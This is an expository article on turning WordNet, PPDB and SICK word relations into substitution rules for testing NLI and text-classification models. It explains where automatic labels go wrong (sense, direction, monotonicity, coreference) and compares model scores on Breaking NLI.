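# Synonym and paraphrase rules from lexical resources as robustness tests for language models

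## Lexical resources, word substitution and what a robustness test measures

A substitution test shows whether a language model responds to the meaning of a text or to its wording. The tester replaces a word and compares the model's answers before and after. For example, "The nurse shut the door" describes the same event as "The nurse closed the door", but "The nurse opened the door" contradicts it.

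Suppose a model reads that someone closed a door and has to say whether the door ended up closed. The correct answer, or label, is yes. Replacing "closed" with "shut" is a label-preserving substitution, because the correct answer is still yes. Replacing it with "opened" is a label-changing substitution, because the correct answer becomes no, which the tester knows in advance.

A model that changes its answer when the synonym "shut" is substituted either depends on the particular word or never learned that the two words can mean the same thing. If it keeps its answer when the antonym "opened" is substituted, it has missed the change in meaning, as a model that mostly counts shared words would, because the rest of the sentence is identical. Either kind of test is easy to pass alone for a bad reason, since a program that always gives the same answer passes every synonym test, and one that changes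 its answer whenever a word changes passes every antonym test.

Testing at scale takes thousands of swaps. Testers usually draw them from dictionaries of word relations, paraphrase collections or sentence pairs that people have compared, and turn them into substitution rules. Each rule replaces a word or phrase x with y and specifies the label that the result should have. *AdvEntuRe* (Kang, Khot and colleagues, 2018) needed only a handful of general templates to turn large lexical resources into training examples. Getting the label right is harder than finding x and y, and the typical mistakes differ from one resource to the next.

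### Two tasks

Much of the work on substitution uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014), the report on a competition for systems that interpret sentences, defines the three possible labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

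Word swaps suit natural language inference (NLI) because the original sentence can serve as the premise and the altered one as the hypothesis. Replacing "closed" with "shut" gives an entailment, and replacing it with "opened" gives a contradiction if both sentences describe the same door at the same moment. Nobody has to label the new pair by hand. A tester can also swap a word in one sentence of an existing pair, but must then justify keeping or changing the original label.

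The other common task is text classification, in which a model assigns a whole text to one of a few categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the category. Replacing it with an antonym may change it, depending on whether the word, in a review for example, expressed the reviewer's opinion.

### A dictionary arranged by sense

WordNet is an English dictionary that lexicographers built by hand for programs to use. Its basic unit is the synset, a group of words that share one sense (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). The noun "leaf" belongs to three synsets. One also contains "leafage" and "foliage", another also contains "folio", and the third contains only "leaf", meaning the hinged flap of a table or door.

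Links between the entries record other relations. Antonyms are opposites, such as "wet" and "dry". A hypernym is a more general word, as "tree" is to "maple", and a hyponym is a more specific one, as "sugar maple" is to "maple". Hypernymy is transitive, so a program can replace "sugar maple" with "maple", "tree" or "plant". Words directly under the same hypernym are co-hyponyms, which Miller calls sisters. Each relation suggests a label for the changed sentence. A synonym should preserve the answer and an antonym should reverse it, while replacing a word with its hypernym yields an entailment only in some positions in a sentence.

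In 1995 WordNet held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses. It covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but omits some 300 prepositions, pronouns and determiners, so it has no substitutes for words like "into". Only about 40% of the words it does cover have synonyms, so a synonym test built on WordNet alone cannot replace the majority of them.

The typical error with a hand-built dictionary is a sense mismatch, in which a program replaces a word with a synonym that belongs to a different sense of it. This is a bigger worry than false entries. For example, "folio" is a correct synonym of "leaf", but replacing "leaf" with "folio" in "A leaf fell from the oak" produces nonsense. Miller put the share of words with more than one sense at about 17%, but the share is higher in running text because everyday words tend to be the ambiguous ones. The noun "flight" has eight senses.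 WordNet lists a word's senses but provides no way to choose between them, and Miller described such a method as an unmet requirement. Miller also cited experiments in which the general topic of a text identified the right sense only about 80% of the time.

### Paraphrases harvested from translations

The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) is larger than resources compiled by lexicographers, but less carefully made. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) built it from more than 106 million sentence pairs, each an English sentence and its translation into one of 22 languages. Their method, pivoting, assumes that two English phrases with the same foreign translation mean the same thing. For example, "festgenommen" is matched with "thrown into jail" in one place in the German texts and with "imprisoned" in another, so the two English phrases become a paraphrase pair.

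Most phrases have several translations, and each of those leads back to several English phrases. To rank the candidates, the database gives each a probability. For an English phrase e1, a candidate paraphrase e2 and foreign phrases f:

p(e2 | e1) ≈ Σ_f p(e2 | f) · p(f | e1)

For every foreign phrase f, the formula multiplies the chance that e1 translates into f by the chance that f translates back into e2, then adds up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "closed" becomes "geschlossen" 70% of the time and "zugemacht" 10% of the time, and that these translate back into "shut" 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. If no other translation leads to "shut", the score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.18.

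The first release contained over 220 million English entries. Only about 8 million pair one word with another, while about 73 million involve longer phrases and 140 million are grammatical patterns with slots, such as one relating "the X of the Y" to "the Y's X". The total includes 52 million entries that map an expression to itself.

Pivoting fails when the software that matches words across a sentence pair matches the wrong ones, and when the foreign word is itself ambiguous. German "Bank" means both a bank and a bench, so the two English words can look like paraphrases. Loose translation also causes errors, as when a translator writes "the country" where the original named Kuwait. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues sorted samples of the database by the relation between the two phrases. They found true equivalents ("distant" and "remote") alongside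 one-way entailments ("little girl" and "girl"), loosely associated words ("swim" and "water") and unrelated ones ("car" and "family"). They also found opposites, such as "close" and "open", so a tester who treated every PPDB pair as synonyms could turn the nurse's sentence into its contradiction and mark the result as label-preserving.

How often this happens depends on how much of the database the tester uses. PPDB comes in six nested sizes, from S to XXXL, with the best-scoring pairs in the smallest. Pavlick and colleagues sampled pairs and found that those in S, which has roughly 700,000 pairs, were most often equivalent, while those in XXXL, which has over 77 million, were most often unrelated.

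In *PPDB 2.0* (2015), Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues improved the ranking by having five people rate each of 26,455 pairs from 1 to 5 and fitting a regression model to the average ratings. The rank correlation between the database's scores and human judgement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. For "berries", the old ranking put "embayments" first and "racks" third, while the new one starts with "strawberries", "raspberries", "blueberries" and "blackberries".

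None of those is a synonym of "berries", so the second addition in version 2.0 matters more for substitution rules. It marks every pair with an entailment relation: equivalent, more specific, more general, exclusive, otherwise related or unrelated. "Strawberries" is marked as more specific than "berries", and "fruits" as more general. A tester can use these relations to select pairs for both label-preserving and label-changing rules.

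A classifier assigned the marks, however, and it makes mistakes. In the evaluation by Pavlick and colleagues, it agreed with human annotators on 79% of about 5,000 phrase pairs. It labelled 523 pairs equivalent, but the annotators had judged only 368 of those to be equivalent. Most of the other 155 paired a general term with a specific one, and only nine were mutually exclusive. A list of "equivalent" pairs from PPDB 2.0 therefore contains few opposites, but nearly a third of its pairs may be more loosely related than synonyms.

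Choosing pairs by their quality score does not fully solve this either. In *Simple PPDB*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch had crowd workers rate paraphrases of 1,000 phrases from a high-scoring part of the database, sampled evenly across quality scores. The average rating was below 3 out of 5 for 62% of the rules, which the researchers took to mean a substantial difference in meaning. The even sampling included more weak pairs than a tester would get by taking only the top of each list. However, the raters saw the phrases in isolation, and a pair that passes on its own can still fail in a particular sentence.

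PPDB's advantage is its wider coverage. Pavlick and colleagues count 1.6 million words in PPDB and 155,000 in WordNet, and PPDB also includes multiword phrases.

### Sentence pairs that people have compared

SICK, short for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge, contains 9,840 pairs of whole English sentences, which Marelli and colleagues prepared for the 2014 competition. They simplified captions of photographs and short videos, then rewrote each one in ways that had predictable effects on its meaning. For example, they turned "The turtle is following the fish" into a near-paraphrase about a red fish, a denial ("The turtle isn't following the fish") and a sentence with the roles reversed ("The fish is following the turtle"). For each pair, ten people rated how related the two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5 and chose an NLI label. The average rating became the pair's relatedness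 score, and the majority choice became its label. When two sentences differ in a single word, a tester can take the two differing words as a candidate rule with a human label attached.

Having both judgements on the same pairs makes it possible to see how poorly relatedness stands in for equivalence. Adding together the counts that Marelli and colleagues give for the training and test halves produces this distribution:

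| Relatedness score | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 1 | 0 | 922 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 118 | 1,253 |
| 3–4 | 136 | 994 | 2,742 |
| 4–5 | 2,682 | 312 | 678 |
| All pairs | 2,821 | 1,424 | 5,595 |

Placing every pair at the middle of its band gives rough mean scores of 4.4 for entailment, 3.6 for contradiction and 3.1 for neutral. People rate contradictory sentences as more related than neutral ones, which is reasonable because "The nurse opened the door" has the same actor and object as the original and concerns the same property of the door, while a neutral sentence may be about something else. A tester who accepted every SICK pair scoring above 4 as a paraphrase would collect 3,672 pairs, of which 990 (27%) would be contradictory or neutral.

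Automatic measures of word similarity have the same weakness. Many of them compare the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same ones. When Pavlick and colleagues ranked phrase pairs by one such measure, "large" and "small" were near the top, as were "different" and "same". A classifier that used evidence only from English text misclassified 26% of mutually exclusive pairs as equivalent. With evidence from translations, the figure was 6%, because a translator seldom translates "large" and "small" as the same word.

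SICK's labels are also flawed. Contradiction should hold in both directions, but in *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva counted 611 pairs, about 6% of the dataset, that annotators marked as contradictory in only one direction. Much of this inconsistency came from the word "a". In one pair, the first sentence puts "a fearful little boy" on a climbing wall and the second puts "a fearful little boy" on the ground. Both sentences can be true if these are different boys, and the annotators had no instructions on whether to treat them as the same boy. The opening example is cleaner than many real test items because "the nurse" and "the door" avoid this ambiguity.

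Some sentence pairs have no settled label even when everyone agrees that both sentences refer to the same people and things. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022) discusses the change from "The woman is cutting a tomato" to "The woman is slicing a tomato". Logically the pair is neutral, because she might be cutting the tomato into squares, but most people would probably accept it as an entailment. A rule that replaces "cutting" with "slicing" therefore has two defensible labels, and whether a model passes depends on which one the test uses.

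SICK also shows why accuracy on an ordinary test set can mislead. One team in the 2014 competition reported that checking for negative words detected 86.4% of the contradictions. Marelli and colleagues called this approach very brittle. It would miss a one-word swap such as "The nurse opened the door", which contradicts the original sentence without using "not" or "no".

### Counting the failures

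Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly. After a label-preserving substitution in each item, it gets 9 of those 90 wrong and 3 of the other 10 right, leaving 84 correct answers. The accuracy drop, the difference between accuracy before and after substitution, is 6 percentage points.

In that figure, gains offset losses. The flip rate counts only the losses. It is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the substitution, here 9 of 90, or 10%. (Dividing by all 100 items would give 9%, so a paper that publishes a flip rate should state the denominator.) The two measures can differ widely. If a model loses 10 correct answers and gains 10, its accuracy does not drop, even though the change of wording altered 20 of the 100 results.

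The arithmetic is the same for a label-changing substitution, but the answer after the swap has to match the new label, so a model that repeats its old answer counts as wrong.

Both measures apply when the tester fixes the substitutions beforehand. A synonym attack instead searches through many possible substitutions for one that makes the model answer wrongly. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct items for which the search finds one. If it succeeds on 63 of the 90, the rate is 70%, and accuracy under attack is 27%. The same model can have a flip rate of only 10%. If every altered version of a text had an independent 10% chance of producing an error, a search through 20 versions would find at least one error in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the texts. Real versions of a text are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but the success rate still depends heavily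 on how many substitutions the search may try.

All three measures depend on validity, meaning that the altered text has the label the test assigns to it. Suppose that 6 of the 100 "synonyms" in the example had changed the correct answer. A model that answered every original and altered item correctly would be marked wrong on those six, and its measured accuracy would drop by 6 points, the same drop as the unreliable model above. An attack makes the distortion worse, because its search keeps substitutions that change the model's answer, and bad synonyms are among the most likely to do so.

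## When a word relation fixes the label

Nobody reads most of the items in a large substitution test, so the program that swaps the words must also label the results. The simplest method gives each word relation a fixed label, so that synonyms always produce entailment and antonyms always produce contradiction, regardless of the sentence. Kang and colleagues used this method in AdvEntuRe, which they built to produce extra training examples for NLI models. They defined its rules precisely enough for a reader to work out when the labels are wrong.

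### A rewriting function and a label

An AdvEntuRe rule consists of a partial function f, which changes a sentence s into a new sentence f(s), and a label g, which gives the relation from s to f(s). The function is partial because it returns nothing for a sentence that lacks the word it replaces. For example, the rule that replaces "car" with its hypernym "vehicle" has the label "entails". It changes "A man is driving the car" to "A man is driving the vehicle", and the label means that the first sentence entails the second.

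The label depends only on where the rule came from:

| Source | Relation of the new word y to the old word x | Label from s to f(s) |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | hypernym | entailment |
| WordNet | synonym | entailment |
| WordNet | antonym | contradiction |
| PPDB | paraphrase | entailment |
| SICK | x and y are where two compared sentences differ | the label of that SICK pair |

AdvEntuRe also uses a hand-written rule that negates the verb and labels the result a contradiction, and neural networks that generate a new sentence to fit a requested label.

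The paper's appendix lists about 116,000 rules from WordNet, 12,511 from SICK (12,508 in the main text) and 6,977,679 from PPDB. The main text mentions only 24,273 PPDB pairs, all from S, PPDB's most accurate size, where an entailment label is more often correct.

Beltagy, Roller and colleagues extracted the SICK rules for a different purpose in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015). Their program aligned the two sentences of a pair and turned whatever differed into a rule. In their system, each rule was a logical formula, and the logic accounted for the rest of the sentence. For example, because negation reverses the direction of a rule, they could use the rule that whoever laughs also smiles to show that an ogre who does not smile does not laugh. Kang and colleagues kept only the two phrases and the label, and ignored where the phrases had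 appeared in the sentence. One of their printed examples turns "a dirt bike rider" into "a dirt bike man on yellow bike".

Kang and colleagues check only the part of speech of the word being replaced. When tags are available, the word must have the same part of speech in the sentence as in the rule, and WordNet swaps apply only to nouns and verbs. This prevents a program from replacing "leaves" with "foliage" in "The train leaves at noon". The check cannot distinguish two senses of the same noun, and it does not account for a "no" or "not" elsewhere in the sentence. Kang and colleagues call their use of the resources "context-agnostic" and leave a more careful version to future work.

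A rule can also run in the wrong direction. The appendix gives "car ⇒ cabin car" as a WordNet example, but a cabin car is the crew's wagon on a freight train, so the arrow points from a general word to a specific one. Similarity scores would not catch this because, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out, a symmetric measure gives "dog" and "animal" the same score in either order. The same study found that language models represent hypernymy better than hyponymy, so asking a model for the direction is not a safe substitute for looking it up.

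### Labels for altered pairs

A program makes what Kang and colleagues call a first-order example by applying a rule to a single sentence. The example consists of the original sentence, the altered version and the label g. These examples can be easy, since the two sentences differ by only a word or so. A second-order example replaces a sentence in an existing pair with its altered version. Suppose the premise p, "A man is playing soccer", entails the hypothesis h, "A man is playing a game". Replacing "man" with "person" in h gives "A person is playing a game", which p also entails.

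AdvEntuRe derives the new label from the label of the original pair and the label of the swap. If the result is "undefined", it produces no example.

| Label from p to h | Label of the swap | Altered hypothesis: p to f(h) | Altered premise: f(p) to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment | undefined |
| entailment | contradiction | contradiction | undefined |
| entailment | neutral | neutral | neutral |
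| contradiction | entailment | undefined | undefined |
| contradiction | contradiction | undefined | undefined |
| contradiction | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The "entailment" and "contradiction" entries in the third column are sound. If p guarantees h, and h rules out f(h), then p rules out f(h). But only one of the ten "neutral" entries holds in every case.

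In the table, entailment followed by neutral gives neutral, which can be wrong. For example, "A man in a red hat sings" entails "A man sings", which is neutral towards "A man in a hat sings", but the first sentence entails the last.

Ordinary WordNet rules produce similar errors. The premise "A dog is running" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A poodle is running" because the dog may be another breed. Replacing "poodle" with its hypernym "dog" makes the hypothesis identical to the premise, but the table labels the pair neutral. Antonym rules can also give the wrong label. "The soup is not cold" is neutral towards "The soup is hot" because the soup may be lukewarm. Replacing "hot" with "cold" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise, but the table again gives neutral.

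When the premise is altered, the label "neutral" is reliable only if the original premise p is neutral towards the hypothesis h and p entails the altered premise f(p). In that case f(p) contains no information that p lacks, so it cannot entail or contradict h when p does neither.

The table comes from natural logic, an approach that works out what follows from a sentence by editing its words directly, without translating it into a formal language. In 2009 MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, distinguished seven relations that two expressions can have, which map onto the three NLI labels as follows:

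| Relation | Example | NLI label |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | European, French | neutral |
| negation (one or the other, never both) | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation (never both, possibly neither) | cat, dog | contradiction |
| cover (at least one, possibly both) | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
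| independence | hungry, hippo | neutral |

They then worked out which relations can result when one relation is followed by another. Of the 49 combinations, 32 give a single relation and 17 leave several possible. For instance, forward entailment followed by independence can result in forward entailment, alternation or independence, so any of the three NLI labels is possible. In the red-hat example the second step is a reverse entailment, which allows even more relations.

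In their software, MacCartney and Manning replaced each uncertain result with independence. This is safe for a program that draws conclusions, since at worst it misses an inference, but a test that did the same would mark a model wrong for finding the missed entailment. Kang and colleagues cite Icard and Moss (2014), *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, for the operation behind their table. In that paper, # stands for a relation that holds between any two expressions and therefore conveys nothing. AdvEntuRe uses # for "neutral", which is a definite claim that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

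Kang and colleagues report that their rules produce more neutral examples than any other kind. They discard some to keep the three labels in proportion, but this does not correct the neutral examples that remain.

Of the seven relations, equivalence is the most useful to a tester. When a swap produces an equivalent sentence, the pair keeps its label, whatever that label is and whether the swap is in the premise or the hypothesis. AdvEntuRe can't apply this rule because it groups synonyms with hypernyms under entailment. It therefore produces no example when "shut" replaces "closed" in a premise that entails its hypothesis, although the label is certain. A tester who records equivalence separately can keep all such examples.

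### Words that reverse the direction

This assumes that the first-order label g is right. It often is, as when "A dog barks" entails "An animal barks". But "No dog barks" does not entail "No animal barks", because a seal might be barking. A program that labels every hypernym swap as entailment mislabels the second pair.

The two sentences differ in monotonicity, which Icard and Moss define in terms of order. A function is monotonic if a ≤ b guarantees f(a) ≤ f(b), and antitonic if a ≤ b guarantees f(b) ≤ f(a). Doubling a number is monotonic, since 3 < 4 gives 6 < 8. Changing its sign is antitonic, since 3 < 4 gives −4 < −3. For words, "≤" means "is more specific than", and for sentences it means "entails". The frame "A … barks" keeps the order of "dog" and "animal", while "No … barks" reverses it.

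Linguists call a position upward if a more general word preserves truth there, and downward if a more specific one does. Some positions are neither. Words such as "every" and "no" determine the direction for the noun they introduce and for the rest of the sentence, sometimes differently:

| Word | Its noun | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
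| every | downward | upward |
| most | neither | upward |
| exactly two | neither | neither |

"Every dog barks" entails "Every poodle barks", which has a more specific noun, and "Every dog makes a noise", which has a more general verb. In a downward position, such as that of "dog" here, the usual labels are reversed, so substituting a hyponym gives entailment and substituting a hypernym gives neutral.

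Reversals can cancel. In "Nobody can enter without pants", an example from MacCartney and Manning, both "without" and "nobody" reverse the order, so the position of "pants" is upward and the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". To find the direction, a program parses the sentence and counts the reversing words that apply to the position. The position is upward if the count is even and downward if it is odd, provided that no word such as "exactly" blocks the inference.

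Synonyms need none of this, because swapping them preserves equivalence in both upward and downward positions. For antonyms, the direction alone does not determine the label. MacCartney and Manning observe that "everyone was early" excludes "everyone was late", while "someone was early" is compatible with "someone was late". "Early" is in an upward position in both cases. If everyone was early and everyone was late, each person would have been both, which is impossible. With "someone", the early person and the late person can be different people. Negation also removes the contradiction. "The soup is not hot" is compatible with "the soup is not cold", because soup can be neither.

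With co-hyponyms, such as "cat" and "dog", the label also depends on world knowledge. Someone who eats cats may also eat dogs, but someone married to a German is not married to an Italian, assuming the person has one spouse with one nationality.

Labels that ignore sentence context are still in use. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026), a step up the hierarchy of concepts establishes entailment, while a step down, an antonym or a co-hyponym indicates non-entailment. The step from "person" to "man" is therefore not an entailment under these definitions, even though "No person came" entails "No man came".

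### Whether both sentences describe the same thing

Logically, the antonym rule should fail on most picture captions because, as with the little boys in SICK, "A man is asleep" and "A man is awake" can describe different people. Many NLI datasets still label such pairs as contradictions. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues discuss two sentences, one saying a boat sank in the Pacific and the other saying a boat sank in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. For their dataset SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs based on picture captions, they required both sentences in a pair to describe one scenario from the same perspective.

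*PropSegmEnt* (2022) calls this assumption reference determinacy. It gives an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a lonely road and the other a crowd of people, and notes that without the assumption the label would probably be neutral. The assumption is easiest to convey for concrete scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman had to develop new instructions by trial and error when they extended the task to abstract texts, such as government documents, for MultiNLI, a second large NLI dataset (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017).

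AdvEntuRe's antonym rule therefore suits SNLI, one of the two datasets for which Kang and colleagues used it, better than strict logic would suggest. The same rule would mislabel pairs from news reports about different events. SICK falls between these cases because its annotators were not told whether to assume that both sentences described the same person and event. When Kalouli and colleagues corrected SICK's one-directional contradictions, they made that assumption only if each sentence made a single statement and the two were close in meaning. They admit that closeness is hard to define and that annotators may judge it differently.

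### Datasets that compute the direction

Several datasets from 2019 and 2020 use WordNet relations but take the position of the word into account. The largest, *HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), was built from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts with grammatical analyses and WordNet senses. A program found words such as "every", "no" and "if", worked out the direction of the phrases they govern, and replaced a word with a hypernym or hyponym or removed a modifier. The direction and the type of change together determined the label. Swapping the premise and hypothesis gave a second pair with its own label. HELP has about 36,000 pairs, 21,192 of them downward inferences.

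Computing the direction did not guarantee natural sentences. The researchers checked 500 pairs by hand and found 146 unnatural. In one, "driving experience" became "driving happening", because "happening" is a hypernym of one sense of "experience". The researchers kept such pairs because HELP was for training.

MED, which is for testing, relies more on people. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) computed the direction of a phrase and then asked crowd workers to make that phrase more specific. They labelled the resulting pair entailment if the direction was downward and non-entailment if it was upward. Three other workers judged each of the 15,339 pairs, and all three gave the computed label for only 3,354 of them (21.9%). Workers could also answer that a sentence was unnatural, so this low figure reflects unnatural sentences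 as well as disputed labels. The researchers built the crowdsourced part of MED from those 3,354 pairs. MED has 5,382 pairs in total, including examples from linguistics publications and earlier test sets.

Even a filter this strict can let a doubtful label through. In one MED item, "He approached the boy reading a magazine" is labeled as entailing the same sentence with "book" in place of "magazine". Workers only made phrases more specific, so this pair must come from a later step in which the researchers swapped premise and hypothesis. The workers would have judged the original direction, from "book" to "magazine", and correctly found no entailment. The swapped pair is an entailment only if a magazine is a kind of book.

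Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used a narrower and cleaner design in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They wrote the 2,678 pairs of their dataset, MoNLI, by hand, replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a WordNet hypernym or hyponym that also occurs in SNLI, provided that the result was coherent. In 1,202 pairs, the noun is in the scope of "not". For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse pair is neutral. A program can label every pair by looking up the word relation and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

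Models of the time behaved much like the context-blind rule on these datasets. After training on SNLI, BERT, then a leading language model, scored 94.4% on the MoNLI pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT must have answered as if "not" were absent. On MED, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 82.7% on upward inferences and 22.8% on downward ones. A shortage of relevant training examples explains much of this. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 SNLI examples with negation in both sentences, and Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the MultiNLI training set.

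Whether more training examples fix the problem depends on how much a model has to learn. After training on some of the negated MoNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on others whose nouns it had never seen under negation, and it stayed almost as accurate on SNLI. But MoNLI only requires a model to detect "not", while MED has dozens of reversing expressions, including "lack of", "hardly" and "unless". Adding HELP to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on downward inferences to 70.3% but lowered it on upward ones to 76.0%. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone gave the same answers when the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", although only "few" reverses the order. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) later split HELP so that no sentence frame appeared in both training and test data, which prevents a model from memorising the direction of each frame.

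Balancing the two directions also removes a clue that lets a model guess the label without reasoning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined pairs of general and specific words in Levy/Holt, an NLI dataset. Entailed hypotheses contained 92 general words and 65 specific ones, while the other hypotheses contained 56 and 101. General words also tend to be more frequent, so a model can score above chance by preferring hypotheses with common words. If a test contained only hypernym swaps in upward positions, a more general word in the hypothesis would always indicate entailment.

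### The wrong sense, or part of a longer expression

A rule with the right direction can still produce a false label when it uses the wrong sense of a word. Kang and colleagues give an example in which "a dirt bike rider catches some air" becomes "a dirt bike rider catches some atmosphere", labeled "entails". "Air" and "atmosphere" are synonyms in WordNet, and both are nouns, so the swap passes the part-of-speech check. But to catch air is to leave the ground, and no sense of "atmosphere" fits that idiom.

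One example in HELP applies the logic correctly but relies on the wrong sense of a word. It derives "If there's no facility, there's no whisky" from "If there's no water, there's no whisky". "No" and "if" each reverse the direction of entailment, so the position of "water" is upward and replacing it with a hypernym should give entailment. But in WordNet, "facility" is a hypernym of "water" only in the sense of a water supply system, and the sentence is about the liquid used to make whisky.

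Choosing the right sense would still not help when the word is part of a longer expression. A PPDB rule in AdvEntuRe turns "dirt bike" into "dirt motorcycle". "Motorcycle" is a fair replacement for "bike" here, and a reader can guess the meaning, but "dirt motorcycle" is not the name of the vehicle. Quotation is a stricter case, since "The sign said 'shut'" does not entail "The sign said 'closed'". Human readers have to judge how often automatic swaps go wrong in these ways.

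### The same swap in another task

Everything so far concerns NLI labels. In text classification, whether a swap preserves the label depends on the categories. Replacing "rose" with "fell" in "Shares in the airline rose after the announcement" changes the sentiment from positive to negative for an investor, but the topic is still business. A test that treats this antonym swap as label-changing would mark a topic classifier's correct answer as an error.

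Swapping in a synonym can also change the label in some tasks. MED has a pair in which "Tom is no longer a child" becomes "Tom is no longer a kid". The sentences are paraphrases, so the swap preserves an NLI label, but it could change the answer in a task that rates formality. Replacing a word with its hypernym gives entailment in NLI and usually preserves the topic, but replacing "poodle" with "dog" removes the answer to a question about the breed.

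Even within NLI, datasets use different labels. SciTail, which Khot, Sabharwal and Clark built from science questions, has only "entails" and "neutral". To use it, Kang and colleagues mapped the contradictions from their rules to "neutral" and discarded the examples that their rules had labelled neutral. MED merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment", so a model loses no points there for confusing the two.

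### A checklist for trusting the label

A program can check the direction of a relation and the position of a word fairly well. Sense and idiom still need a reader. The label of a substitution rule is trustworthy under these conditions:

- The relation holds in the order of the swap, from the old word to the new one, and the resource lists it for the sense that the word has in this sentence.
- The old word is free to vary. It is not part of an idiom, a compound, a name or a quotation.
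- For a hypernym or hyponym, someone has worked out whether the position is upward, downward or neither, and the label follows from that.
- For an antonym or co-hyponym labelled as a contradiction, both sentences describe the same thing at the same time, and no "not" or "someone" makes them compatible.
- If the tester alters one sentence of an existing pair, the swap is a true equivalence, or the two labels combine into a certain entailment or contradiction. A person has confirmed any other label, particularly "neutral".
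- The label answers the question that the task asks, in the categories that the dataset uses.

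## Test sets that ask whether a model knows what a swapped word does

In 2018 the leading NLI models matched people on SNLI. ESIM, for example, labelled 87.9% of the test pairs correctly, against an estimated 87.7% for a human reader. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested how much such scores reflected knowledge of word meaning. The two sentences in each pair of its test set, known as Breaking NLI, differ in a single word or short phrase, so labelling a pair requires almost nothing beyond knowing what the differing words mean.

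### How Breaking NLI was built

Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. They chose synonyms and hypernyms to produce entailments, and antonyms and mutually exclusive co-hyponyms to produce contradictions. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar". A man could hold both, so the pair is a contradiction only if the reader assumes, as SNLI's annotators did, that a caption mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene.

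The replacement words came mostly from websites for learners of English and fall into 14 groups, such as colours, drinks and countries. All of them occur in SNLI's training data. The number of examples containing each word ranges from 1 for "Portugal" to 248,051 for "man", with a median of about 150. Failures therefore cannot be explained by words missing from the training data, although a model has little chance to learn a word that occurs once in half a million pairs.

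A program then discarded every sentence in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that appears fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This is a simple way to catch swaps inside names and fixed expressions. For instance, it removes "Michael Syria", which results from swapping countries in a sentence about Michael Jordan.

Three crowd workers checked each remaining pair. They said whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. If any worker judged the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical, the pair was discarded. Otherwise, the majority answers to the other two questions determined the label. These answers correctly labelled the change from "A couple drinking wine" to "A couple drinking champagne" as neutral, whereas AdvEntuRe bases its labels on the word relation alone.

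The finished set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, so people find it easier than SNLI itself. The overall score is hard to interpret because most of the pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the original study. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set for training or as a main test.

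### A dictionary lookup beats the neural models

The study compared three neural models that learned only from sentence pairs and word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the contexts they occur in. Decomposable Attention matches each word of one sentence with similar words in the other. ESIM also aligns words, but first processes each sentence in order. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder condenses each sentence into a vector before comparing the two. A fourth model, KIM, is a version of ESIM that also receives the WordNet relations between aligned words.

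| System | Training data | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.6% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| KIM | SNLI | 88.6% | 83.5% |
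| WordNet lookup | none | – | 85.8% |

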